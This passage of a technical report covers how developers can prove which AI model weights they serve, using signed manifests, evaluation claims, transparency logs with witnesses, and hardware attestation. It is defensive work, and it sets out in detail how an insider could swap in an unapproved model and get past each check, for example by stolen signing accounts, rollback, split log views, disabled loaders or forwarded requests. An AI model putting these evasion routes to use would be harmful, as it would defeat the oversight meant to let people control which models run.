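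These are all public models, and there is much less evidence about the private checkpoints of frontier developers. Google has come closest to saying that it signs them. In a 2024 white paper, it said it was "in the process of adopting" signed records that tie each model to the automated account that trained it. Google could then check all its models against the expected keys, so that an insider could not change the weights undetected. It already recorded a SHA-256 digest for each model. Google did not say in the white paper when it would finish the work.

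In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic listed signed code changes, signature checks in its build pipeline, and a rule that a second person must approve access to weights. It also required integrity verification from partners that host its models. The list, which Anthropic said was incomplete, did not include signed checkpoints. The ASL-3 standard mainly addresses theft, and it does not cover attacks by "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process the weights and so are best placed to swap a model.

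By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a specific set of weights, and had started signing all the tokens (pieces of text) that pass between its internal systems. These signatures protect the text in transit and are separate from a signature on the checkpoint. An auditor of a frontier developer should therefore ask to see the signed manifests rather than assume they exist.

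### Signing the evaluation results

A valid signature on a manifest shows that the holder of a key or account signed that list of files. It doesn't show whether the signer tested the model or even ran it. To record what testing was done, other people have to sign claims about the same digest.

CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this digest"), provenance ("this process produced it from these inputs") and properties ("it has this test score"). Each claim names the identity behind it. An evaluation claim is useful to an auditor if it contains at least:

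- the root digest of the checkpoint
- the name and version of the evaluation
- the system prompt, sampling settings and safeguards in use
- the result, and a digest of the full logs
- the identity of whoever ran the test

Because the claim refers to a digest and not to a product name, nobody can transfer a pass to another model by renaming a file. The digest would also reveal when an evaluation used a different checkpoint. For example, a signed claim for Anthropic's expert red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons would contain the digest of an earlier version of Mythos 5. Whoever approved the final version would have to cite the result openly as evidence about a related model and explain why it should apply to the final version too.

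A separate approval claim should list the evaluation claims it relies on. Without an approval claim, a server could treat a valid claim that the model was tested as permission to run it, even if the model failed.

People can sign false claims. CoSAI argues that anyone who discovers a false claim can then trust its author less. This may deter false claims between companies that choose their suppliers, but it does little inside a developer whose servers accept whatever the head of evaluations signs. A digest of the evaluation logs helps more, because an outside auditor can ask for the logs, confirm that nobody has edited them since the claim, and repeat some of the tests.

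Tan and colleagues propose a gate that automatically checks such claims before any model enters a trusted environment, then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. They have not yet reported tests of the design, and they accept that it could not reliably detect a subtle backdoor. The current OMS software also cannot supply all the claims. It signs the list of files, and its developers plan to add model descriptions and other metadata later. A developer that wants signed evaluation results today needs additional in-toto tools or its own format.

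### Copies made for serving

CoSAI advises producers to sign every derived model separately, including quantized ones. The signature on a quantized file shows who vouches for it, but not that it came from the approved checkpoint. The developer can establish that by repeating the conversion or by recording it as it happens.

A second team can provide better evidence by converting the approved files again and checking that it gets the same digest. The first team therefore has to record the converter's exact version and settings, any sample data and any random seed. For the most sensitive models, the second team should use a separate converter, in case the first one is malicious.

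If the developer cannot make a conversion repeatable, it can run the conversion on an isolated machine that few people can access. The machine then signs an in-toto record of the step, and anyone who accepts the record is trusting that machine.

Checking only that each quantized weight is close to the original could let an attacker alter many weights undetected. In the earlier rounding example, the weight 0.07 became 1, which stands for 0.05. An attacker could store it as 2, which stands for 0.10 and is only 0.03 from the original. Some legitimate methods round certain weights to the farther value to reduce the overall error, so a checker that allowed for them would have to accept both values. An attacker who can choose between two values for billions of weights may be able to change the model's behaviour.

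Splitting a model across chips is easier to check if it only rearranges the numbers, because a checker can rejoin the pieces and compare them exactly with the approved weights. The split files will still have new digests, since the OMS software hashes whole files or fixed portions of them. Its developers mention hashing each tensor (block of weights) separately but have not implemented it. Compiling often merges and reorders calculations for a particular chip, so the model developer usually has to repeat or record that step, as with quantization.

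### An example with a 4-bit copy

Suppose a developer approves a model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. The weights take up 16 gigabytes in two files, and the checkpoint also has a configuration file and a tokenizer. The developer then converts the weights to 4 bits. If the converter also stores one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, each weight takes 4.5 bits on average, so the new file is 4.5 gigabytes.

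| Item | Digest in approved checkpoint | Digest in 4-bit copy | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | T | T | Yes |
| Configuration | C | C′ | No, because it now specifies 4-bit weights |
| Weights | W1 and W2 | W′ | No |
| Whole manifest | R | Q | No |

After conversion, only the tokenizer file still matches the approved checkpoint. With some converters, no file would match. For example, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, usually combines the weights, tokenizer and settings in one file. IBM has used it to make 4-bit versions of its Granite code models.

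The developer then connects R to Q with signed claims:

| Claim | Digest | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Passed evaluation X, with logs whose digest is E | R | Evaluation team |
| Approved for release, including in 4-bit form | R | Release committee |
| Converter version 3, with the listed settings, turned R into Q | R and Q | Conversion server |
| A separate run also turned R into Q | R and Q | Second team |
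| Passed a shorter set of safety tests | Q | Evaluation team |
| Approved for production servers | Q | Release committee |

A server first hashes its own files. If the result is Q, it looks for an approval of Q, follows the conversion claims back to R, and checks the evaluation and approval of R. If someone edits the 4-bit file in storage, the server gets a digest other than Q and stops. If someone tampers with the conversion server, that server may sign a claim about an altered copy, but the second team will get Q, so the two claims will disagree.

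Evaluators need to test Q as well because even an honest conversion can change a model's behavior. They could reasonably run fewer tests on Q than on R, as long as the release committee knows this when it signs. A developer that serves a model in two number formats on three types of chip may have to make claims about six derived copies, each with its own digest and conversion record.

### How signing can fail

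**Stolen keys and accounts.** A thief with an accepted key can sign a malicious model, and every server will load it. In the SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI cites as an example of a leaked key, the attackers instead altered the program before SolarWinds signed it with its own key. Short-lived certificates make old keys useless but do not protect against a stolen account. The LiteLLM attacker needed only engineers' access tokens to start and approve a release. If a key leaks, the developer has to stop accepting it and re-sign every legitimate model that depended on it. A trustworthy record of when each signature appeared would let the developer keep the signatures from before the theft.

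A release manager can sign the wrong checkpoint's digest by mistake, and the signature will still be valid. People are bad at comparing 64-character strings, so software should copy the digest directly from the evaluation results into the approval. It should also block the approval if any required evaluation refers to a different digest. A second approver helps only if they retrieve the digest independently.

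A model directory may contain files that the manifest does not cover. By default, the OMS software compares the full list of files in the directory with the list in the manifest, so an extra file causes verification to fail. Sigstore's *Releases* describe an option, added in version 1.1.0, to ignore unsigned files. The signer can also exclude files, which the software then skips automatically during verification. Skipping files is convenient when they do not affect the model, but it is dangerous if the loading software loads any file it finds, because an attacker could add an adapter or a new conversation template without changing a signed file. System prompts are often stored elsewhere, so they need their own manifest.

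Signature checks do not prevent **rollback** to an older approved model. Suppose a developer approves a model in May, discovers in July that it helps with cyberattacks, and replaces it. An insider could then point the servers back to the May files, which still have valid signatures. Short-lived certificates do not prevent this. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify a signature after the certificate expires, because the certificate only had to be valid at the time of signing.

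The release committee can also sign a short statement that identifies the current model to the servers, with a version number, the digest of the model to serve and an expiry date. Each server stores the highest version number it has received and rejects any statement with a lower one. If the committee wants to return to the May model, it signs a new statement with a higher number and the May digest. The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates, works in a similar way. The expiry date stops an attacker from hiding new statements from a server indefinitely, but servers may be unable to restart if the committee fails to renew a statement in time.

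A signature protects a model only if servers refuse to load models that fail the signature check. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization blocks the deployment of software that lacks the required signed approvals, and in June 2025 Sigstore introduced a tool for checking model signatures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The rules that such tools enforce also need protection, because an insider who can edit the list of accepted signers, or turn the check off in an emergency, can deploy an unapproved model without forging a signature.

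The verification software can also have bugs. When verification failed, version 1.0 of the OMS command-line tool still printed a message that it had passed and returned the exit code for success. A deployment script that relied on this exit code would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Operators can catch such faults by regularly giving the deployment system a model with one changed byte and confirming that the system refuses to load it.

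Some operators may check a model only when they download it and then load the same files for months. CoSAI recommends checking again immediately before loading the model into memory. Even then, someone could change a file between the check and the load unless the same process does both. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a separate check could add half an hour to every restart, which gives operators a reason to skip it. Since the server has to read the files anyway, hashing each block as it loads could avoid much of that delay.

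## Recording approved models in a public log

A valid signature on a model doesn't show what else the signer has signed. Suppose a release committee approves a checkpoint with root digest R, and an insider who can sign on the committee's behalf secretly signs a second model, with root digest M. Most servers load R, but those serving a few chosen customers load M. The signature check passes on every server. An auditor who asks for the signed manifest gets the one for R and can't tell from it that another exists.

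The developer can close this gap by recording every approved model in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot quietly edit. If servers refuse to load any model that is missing from the log, the insider has to record M there, where other people can see it.

### Certificate Transparency

The same problem arose earlier with websites. A browser trusts a website's public key because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves certificates for other people's websites. Browsers accepted these certificates because their signatures were valid. As Meiklejohn and colleagues recount, the attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates.

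The Certificate Transparency project's website describes how it works:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of each certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours.
3. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
4. Services called monitors read the new entries and alert website owners to certificates issued in their names.

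*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the newer form of the protocol. It states that the logs are meant to let the affected parties detect a false certificate, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. It adds that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

A model developer could skip the promise in step 2. Authorities issue certificates constantly and cannot delay each one by a day, but a developer approves new models much less often, so its servers can wait until the entry is in the log and then ask for proof that it is there.

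### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A log's entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree. The operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries. (Log engineers call this signed root a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with a model checkpoint.)

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the tree. It works the same way as checking one block of a checkpoint without reading the others. For a log of about a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of a billion entries needs about 960 bytes. Laurie and colleagues prefix an entry with one fixed byte before hashing it, and a pair of hashes with a different byte, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

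A **consistency proof** shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version, in the same order. Suppose the log has four entries and the root k. The developer then approves three more models, whose entries together hash to l, so the new root is H(k ‖ l). An auditor who kept k needs only l to check that H(k ‖ l) matches the new root, which confirms that the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had edited one of them, those entries would no longer hash to k, and the operator could not find a value of l that produced the new root when hashed with k.

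The proof is longer when the older log's size is not a power of two. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log with n entries, so the proof for the log of about a million entries has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator can get past both proofs by showing the servers a version of the log that includes M and the auditors a version that does not. Entries are only ever added to each version, so everyone's proofs are valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy outside their specification.

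The usual remedy is to have independent organisations act as witnesses. A witness remembers the last root it signed for each log. It signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the old one, as transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains. The people or programs that use the log accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, calls the required number a quorum.

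Suppose the two versions of the log agree up to entry 1,000, and entry 1,001 is M in one and something harmless in the other. An honest witness that has signed the harmless version will not sign the other, because no valid consistency proof connects them. With five witnesses and a quorum of q, at least 2q − 5 witnesses would have to sign both versions for both to be accepted. If the quorum is three, one corrupt witness may be enough, since the operator can show one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two. If the quorum is four, the operator needs three corrupt witnesses, but two witnesses going offline would block every new release.

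A witness has no earlier root to compare with the first one it sees, so a new witness adds little until it has followed the log for some time. There may also be few witnesses to choose from. In April 2026, transparency.dev listed staging witnesses, which are for testing, and was still preparing one for production use.

Witnesses see only roots and proofs, so a developer could show the entries only to selected auditors and still have outside witnesses confirm that all the auditors see the same log. But only those auditors could notice a suspicious entry.

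### An entry for a closed model

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people can log false statements too, and advises designers to decide who can check each claim in an entry. For example, anyone can read the log of packages for the programming language Go and confirm that no version of a package has two different digests. In Sigstore's log, only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature in that identity's name was really theirs.

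An entry for a closed model could contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Root of the approved manifest, or a commitment to it | Anyone with access to the files |
| Version name | Product, version and number format | Anyone, by looking for a second digest under the same name |
| Origin | For a derived copy, the approved checkpoint's digest and the conversion claims | A team that can repeat the conversion |
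| Settings | Digests of the system prompt, filters and routing rules | Auditors who can see the settings |
| Evaluations | Digests of the signed claims and their logs | The evaluators, and auditors who can see the logs |
| Approvers | The identity and signature of each | The approvers themselves |
| Time | A timestamp from outside the company | Anyone |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) supports recording the settings and the time. Its design is for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications, and the reference record covers the prompt and scoring rubric as well as the model. A trusted authority timestamps each evaluation, and the timestamp must be earlier than any dispute about the result. Otherwise, the agency could create a convenient record after someone complained.

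An insider could give M a new, dull name, such as "regional test 7", instead of reusing the approved model's name. The log would then contain no duplicate. The entry should therefore also state which service and users the model is for, so that a reader can ask why a regional test has no evaluations.

Nobody can delete an entry, so a developer that withdraws a model has to record the withdrawal in a new entry. The developer can also log the release committee's signed statements about which model is current. Anyone reading the log could then see a return to an older model.

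### What a digest reveals and hides

Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a closed model's weights from a digest of them. They cannot reconstruct the weights or even tell how large the model is. Publishing the full manifest would reveal more, because the number of weight files is a clue to the model's size.

A bare digest lets anyone with a copy of the files confirm that they match it. Auditors need this, but a buyer of stolen weights could also use the digest to check that the weights are genuine. Outsiders could also discover that a company's "own" model is an exact copy of a public one. Small files are more exposed, because a configuration has a limited number of plausible values and an outsider can hash guesses until one matches the digest.

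The developer can prevent such guessing with a commitment. It picks a long random number r, keeps it secret, and publishes C = H(R ‖ r) instead of R. Outsiders cannot test guesses against C without knowing r. The developer can later give R and r to an auditor, who recomputes C and compares it with the log. The developer cannot find a different digest and random number that also give C, so it cannot pass off another digest as the one it committed to. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing closed AI services, the provider similarly publishes a hash commitment to its full-precision model at deployment, and auditors can later demand proof that the service's answers are consistent with that model.

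Competitors could also use the log to see when the developer approved a model, how often it releases fixes and how many variants it runs at once. An unannounced entry the day after a public incident would suggest an urgent fix, which might help an attacker exploit the old version before the developer has replaced it everywhere.

A developer can reveal less by logging a commitment at approval and adding the model's name at launch. It could also add blank entries on a fixed schedule to hide how many models it approves. But any unopened entry could be a commitment to M, so auditors need to be able to open every entry, including the blank ones.

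### Logs in use today

The most established log for model signatures is Rekor, the public log behind Sigstore's short-lived certificates. It also holds signatures on ordinary software and returns an inclusion proof for each new entry. Sigstore says one purpose of the log is to keep a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. This works only if the company reads the entries made in its name. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* argues that Rekor itself is not secure enough unless third parties continuously monitor and verify it.

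Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed using Rekor to protect people who download open models. A user who checks the log can be sure of getting the same version as everyone else, rather than one an attacker prepared for that user. They also proposed that developers publish a commitment to their training data, which would let a developer prove whether a particular item was in the committed set without revealing the rest. In their tests, building the commitment for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. An investigator could use such proofs to check whether a known poisoned document was in the data. However, the developer could commit to a cleaner dataset than the one it used, and Meiklejohn and colleagues leave that problem to other methods.

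Apple has applied the idea to Private Cloud Compute, a closed service whose servers handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes digests of the servers' software in an append-only log, and a user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they run software in the log. Meta designed a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, in which a third party keeps the list of digests. In both systems the user's device enforces the check, so someone who controls only the servers cannot turn it off. These logs record software, and they cover a model only if the server's proof must include the digest of the model's weights.

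### Proposals for a fuller record

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a log that follows a model from its training data to deployment. The log stores the known-good digest of each file and a signed record of each step that changes a file. Every record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back through its history. The prototype, built at Intel on an extended version of Rekor, added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. The tests fine-tuned small models, including some that rerank search results and are built on base models of about 2 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of the overhead at a frontier developer. Atlas also assumes that whoever runs the log is honest. A developer worried about its own staff would have to add outside witnesses.

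*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. It is an individual draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, but it is not an IETF standard. According to a notice in the text, such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. This version expired on 2 October 2026.

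Sharif's design has no public log of models. Customers fetch the provider's keys from the provider's own website, so the provider could show selected customers different keys. Customers can also check the digest in an answer's signature against "known-good model versions", but the draft does not specify who keeps the list of those versions. A witnessed log could supply both the keys and the list.

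Another proposal would make the published safety results for closed models checkable by outsiders. It starts from the fact that a product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes, and it has three steps:

1. The developer publishes an identity hash for each deployed snapshot as part of the model's ID, and runs the model in a way that lets others replay its outputs exactly.
2. The tests reported in the system card run inside an enclave, which produces a permanent record with complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and a hardware-signed report.
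3. The developer places a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing it. For example, it might release the copy once public models surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks.

Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that the committed model produced particular outputs without revealing its weights.

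The first step would make an ordinary update visible to customers. It would not expose a dishonest server, which could put the approved hash in its reply while running a different model. Escrow would preserve the weights themselves, since a digest is useless once nobody has the file it came from. Without escrow, a developer under investigation could say that it had deleted the old weights. But the public might have to wait years for the release, and until then the escrowed copy would be another target for thieves. People could also disagree about whether public models had caught up on every risk.

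### The objection that a hash proves little

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and blockchains might be used with AI, lists "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among common misconceptions. Its argument is about blockchains but applies to any public log. A record stating that model X gave answer Z to question Y does not prove that X ran at all. Even if it were proven that X ran, that would not show that X was trustworthy. The survey adds that there is no generally effective method for detecting backdoors, even with access to the weights.

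They are right on each of these points, and a developer that advertised its log as proof of safety would be misleading people. The log is meant only to stop the developer from having one approved model for auditors and another for customers. Allen and colleagues accept a similar use, in which an organisation publishes the hashes of its open-weight models so that users can check that their copy is authentic.

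Customers of a closed model cannot hash the weights themselves, so a logged digest is evidence only if there is another way to check it. An auditor could hash the stored weights, a server could prove which weights it loaded, or someone could replay an answer on the committed model. In each case the auditor needs a reference that the developer could not have chosen afterwards, and the log provides one.

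### Forcing a swap into the open

The insider who wants to serve M now has several options, and a different safeguard has to work against each:

| What the insider does | What should happen | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Serves M without logging it | The server refuses to load M | Servers that demand an inclusion proof |
| Logs M under the approved model's name | Readers find two digests for one name | Someone reading the log |
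| Logs M under a new name, using a stolen approval | The approver sees an approval they never gave | Alerts that go directly to each approver |
| Shows M only in a second version of the log | Too few witnesses sign that version | Independent witnesses and a high enough quorum |
| Turns off the check on the servers | Nothing in the log changes | Proof from each server of what it loaded |

The second and third rows depend on people reading the log. transparency.dev compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras when nobody is watching the screens, which may help explain a theft later but will not stop one. The monitor also has to download every entry, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search for the company's name returned all the matching entries. Downloading everything would be a lot of work for the web's certificates, but a developer that approved ten derived copies a week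 would add only about 500 entries a year.

The people who monitor the log should not be the ones who sign its entries. At LiteLLM, the attacker used one engineer's account to start a release and another's to approve it, and would also have controlled a monitor run from either account. An outside auditor could run a second monitor cheaply.

A waiting period would make monitoring more useful. If servers load a model only when its log entry is at least 24 hours old, the approvers have a day to object before any customer can use it. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception, and the developer should log each use of it because an insider might label an unauthorized model an urgent fix to avoid the wait.

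The first row depends on servers refusing to load models that are missing from the log. Laurie and colleagues expect certificate authorities to log their certificates because browsers will eventually reject any that are missing, and the same incentive can work inside a company. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which a loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with fixed digests, and the program that runs the model cannot load them until they match. A developer could extend such a loader to require an inclusion proof and a quorum of witness signatures. The server can store these with the model and check them offline, so a log failure would delay new releases but would not stop servers from restarting with a model they already have.

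An insider who can replace the loader can remove all of these checks. The log would still list only R and every proof would still be valid, but customers would be talking to M.

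## Making servers prove which weights they load

Remote attestation makes it harder for an insider to hide a replaced loader. The server's processor signs a report of the software the machine started with, using a key the insider does not have. A customer, an auditor or another server checks the report and refuses to send requests to a machine that started anything unapproved.

### From the chip's key to the client's decision

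The server runs the model in an enclave, an environment that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. For large models, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the host's administrators cannot read or change the contents by normal means. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* document the process at two companies that run models in enclaves for customers. The details differ, but the main steps are:

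1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each processor and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise its signatures.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the boot settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. Software in the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the enclave, and the public key becomes part of the evidence.
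4. Each GPU supplies its own signed evidence that it is genuine and has its confidential mode switched on.
5. The client (the software that wants to send a request) sends the server a random number. The processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the public key and the random number.
6. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
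7. If everything matches, the client encrypts its request with the public key from the report. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The public key is just as important because without it, an insider could collect genuine reports from an honest server while a different server answered the requests. Evidence from the GPU is not enough by itself because, as Intel explains, a GPU's enclave relies on the CPU's enclave to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data that passes between them.

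Clients find the approved measurements in signed releases, which both companies record in Sigstore's public log. The client also has to run where the insider cannot alter it, so Cohere supplies a program that customers can run on their own systems. Cohere's web app shows a green shield beside each verified model, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on it, because nothing ties the display to their connection. An auditor should likewise ask for the signed report rather than a dashboard screenshot.

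### Checking the weights as the server reads them

The processor measures the machine at startup, before the server reads the weights from disk. So a basic report would look the same whether the disk held the approved model or M, the insider's unapproved one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design whose enclave program is a generic loader, which a developer can use for many models without changing it. This suits the design's purpose of keeping weights and users' data secret, but proof that the loader is genuine does not identify the model.

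Tinfoil (2026) closes the gap with a tool called Modelwrap, which packs the weights and their configuration into a read-only disk image, divides the image into blocks, and computes the root hash of a Merkle tree over them. Tinfoil writes this hash in a configuration file and puts the file's digest on the kernel's command line, the instructions the kernel receives at start-up. The processor measures the command line, so its signed report now depends on the root hash.

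The kernel then enforces the root hash with dm-verity, a part of Linux that Android phones have used since 2013 to protect their system files. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and checks the hash against the tree. If they don't match, the server gets a read error instead of the data. The program that runs the model needs no changes.

Take a model with 140 GB of weights. Modelwrap uses blocks of 4,096 bytes and SHA-256 digests of 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 digests. Each level of the tree is therefore about 128 times smaller than the one below it:

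| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34.2 million | 140 GB |
| Digests of the weight blocks | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Next level | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Next level | 17 | 70 KB |
| Top block, whose digest is the root hash | 1 | 4 KB |

The tree adds 1.1 GB, or about 0.8%, which matches the overhead Tinfoil measured. To check a block of weights for the first time, the kernel hashes that block and at most four blocks of digests.

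In the vendor's own tests on fast solid-state drives, reading a model that was not already in memory took about 80% longer with dm-verity, so a five-minute load would take about nine minutes. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux kernel to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. A model needs to be packed only once, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2, a 554 GB open model.

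Anyone can download a public model, run Modelwrap on it and compare root hashes. Customers of a closed model can see only whether the root hash changes. To link that hash to the approved checkpoint, the developer needs another signed claim that the served copy with manifest digest Q produces a disk image with root hash V. An auditor with access to the files can check this claim by repeating the packing, because Modelwrap fixes the versions of the tools it uses. The auditor also needs the exact model name. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) documents a version that mixes the name and revision into the hashes, so the same weights under another name give a different root hash.

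Evaluators can use the same technique. Tinfoil (2026) also proposes "verifiable clean rooms", in which an auditor brings the tests, a developer brings the weights, and both get proof of what ran without seeing each other's files. If the evaluation report and the production server's report both depend on V, the auditor does not have to trust the developer's claim about which model passed. The developer could also attest the conversion step. *PALM* (2026) describes a framework, built on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU, that attests properties of language models across training and inference.

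### What the alternatives prove

The simplest alternative is for the operator to rehash the stored files every night. This works on any hardware and does not slow loading. But it shows the operator only what was on the disk at the time of the check, and everyone else has to trust the operator. An insider could install M after one check and restore the approved files before the next, much as the SolarWinds malware restored the original source file after each build.

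A developer could also build the weights into the virtual machine's image, so that the start-up measurements cover them. Tinfoil concluded that this gives the same result as Modelwrap but is less flexible, because each model needs its own complete image. The simpler arrangement might still suit a developer that serves only one or two models.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU. Usually the CPU checks the files and then copies them to the GPU, so someone could change them between the two steps. Hashing the GPU's own copy would check the weights the model actually uses, and the operator could repeat the check while the model is running.

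The proposal is at an early stage. Spoczynski and Melara expect it to cut the time needed to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible because the connection they describe could deliver the weights to the GPU in about three seconds, but their paper contains no timings. Their example loader hashes the file and then reads it from disk again, so an attacker could change the file between the two reads. The hardware attestation in their design also depends on a future extension of Intel TDX.

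| Method | What it proves | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-hash | The stored files were correct at the time of the check | The operator |
| GPU hashing | The copy in GPU memory was correct at the time of the check | The operator now; outsiders if the hardware can attest the check |
| Weights in the machine image | The machine started with the approved weights in its image | Any client that checks the report |
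| dm-verity with an attested root hash | Every block read from the verified disk was correct | Any client that checks the report |

Encrypting the approved weights protects them from theft, but an insider who wants to serve M already has it and does not need the decryption key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a key server releases that key only to an enclave with the right measurements. NVIDIA proposes a similar arrangement for models that run in a customer's own data centre.

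### Who offers attestation today

The language model developer Cohere offers a private deployment called Model Vault Encrypted, which is still in beta. On AMD processors, the customer's own program checks the processor's attestation evidence. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks it and issues a signed pass valid for a few minutes. In both cases, an NVIDIA service checks the GPU's evidence. Each answer comes with an attestation certificate, which the customer can keep as a record of the environment that produced the answer.

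Cohere is less specific about weights than Tinfoil. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, any change to the software image, model or configuration changes the measurements. But the detailed list of measured items (firmware, kernel, root filesystem, containers and GPU) does not mention the weights separately. The measurements would cover the weights if they were in the root filesystem, which dm-verity protects. A customer who needs proof of the model's identity should ask Cohere where the weights are stored and which measurement depends on them.

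Other services make similar checks. For example, COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* lists "model validation" as a separate step from GPU attestation.

Running a model in an enclave seems to add little overhead, at least on one GPU. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 with and without an enclave. With 64 requests at a time, the enclave reduced throughput by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by about 15%. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential AI services, reports that its own software adds a single-digit percentage to the GPU's processing time for each request, on top of any overhead from the enclave hardware.

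No frontier developer appears to offer customers or auditors an attestation that identifies the weights behind its main models. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services in enclaves, and OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building their own. These services are mainly meant to keep users' data private, which they can do without proving which weights they use.

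Anthropic has come closest, with a prototype that ties outputs to weights. Its signatures on internal token traffic have revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company has since renamed the goal from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. Hardware attestation could be one of them.

### What an insider could still change

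dm-verity checks weights on their way from the disk, so it cannot detect changes made in memory afterwards. The enclave keeps the host's administrators out of that memory, but software inside the enclave can still write to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the enclave program reads its input could let an attacker run code there. An inference server may also have a command for replacing weights without a restart, which the production version should leave out.

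Adapters raise a similar problem. If a running server accepts them, an insider can attach one that was never on the verified disk, and the main weights will still match. The developer can turn off runtime adapter loading in the measured configuration and give each permitted adapter its own verified disk. This becomes awkward for a service that combines many adapters and prompt templates on demand. Spoczynski and Melara say current attestation systems cannot verify such a service efficiently.

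The measurement often excludes the system prompt, because a different server adds it before the request reaches the enclave. The developer could move the prompt into the measured configuration, but then every edit would require a restart and a new approved measurement. A more practical option may be for the enclave to sign a digest of the prompt along with each answer.

The serving code needs the most careful review. A program could load the approved weights, pass every dm-verity check, and then forward selected requests to another server running M. The attestation report would still be valid, because it identifies the code but doesn't show what the code does. Reviewers have to check that the program answers from the weights it loaded, and the enclave should block any network connection it does not need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend allowing only a predefined channel to the outside,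 letting every party inspect the source code, and making the build reproducible so that every party can confirm the program matches the source. Frontier developers are unlikely to publish their serving code, but they could show it to an auditor. They also change it often, and each new version needs another review.

An insider could also change the model through the normal release process. Tinfoil's customers connect to a router that runs in an enclave and sends requests only to servers it has verified. The router has a fixed list of the code repository for each model, but it accepts the latest signed release from that repository. Anyone who can publish a release there could therefore change the model, as the LiteLLM attacker did with a software package. The release would appear in the public log, and a customer who had pinned an earlier measurement could refuse it.

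An insider could also start a retired version of the enclave that has a known security flaw, and the processor would sign a genuine report for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. They discuss it as a way to steal weights, but it would also help someone alter them. Clients can prevent it by promptly removing old measurements from their approved lists.

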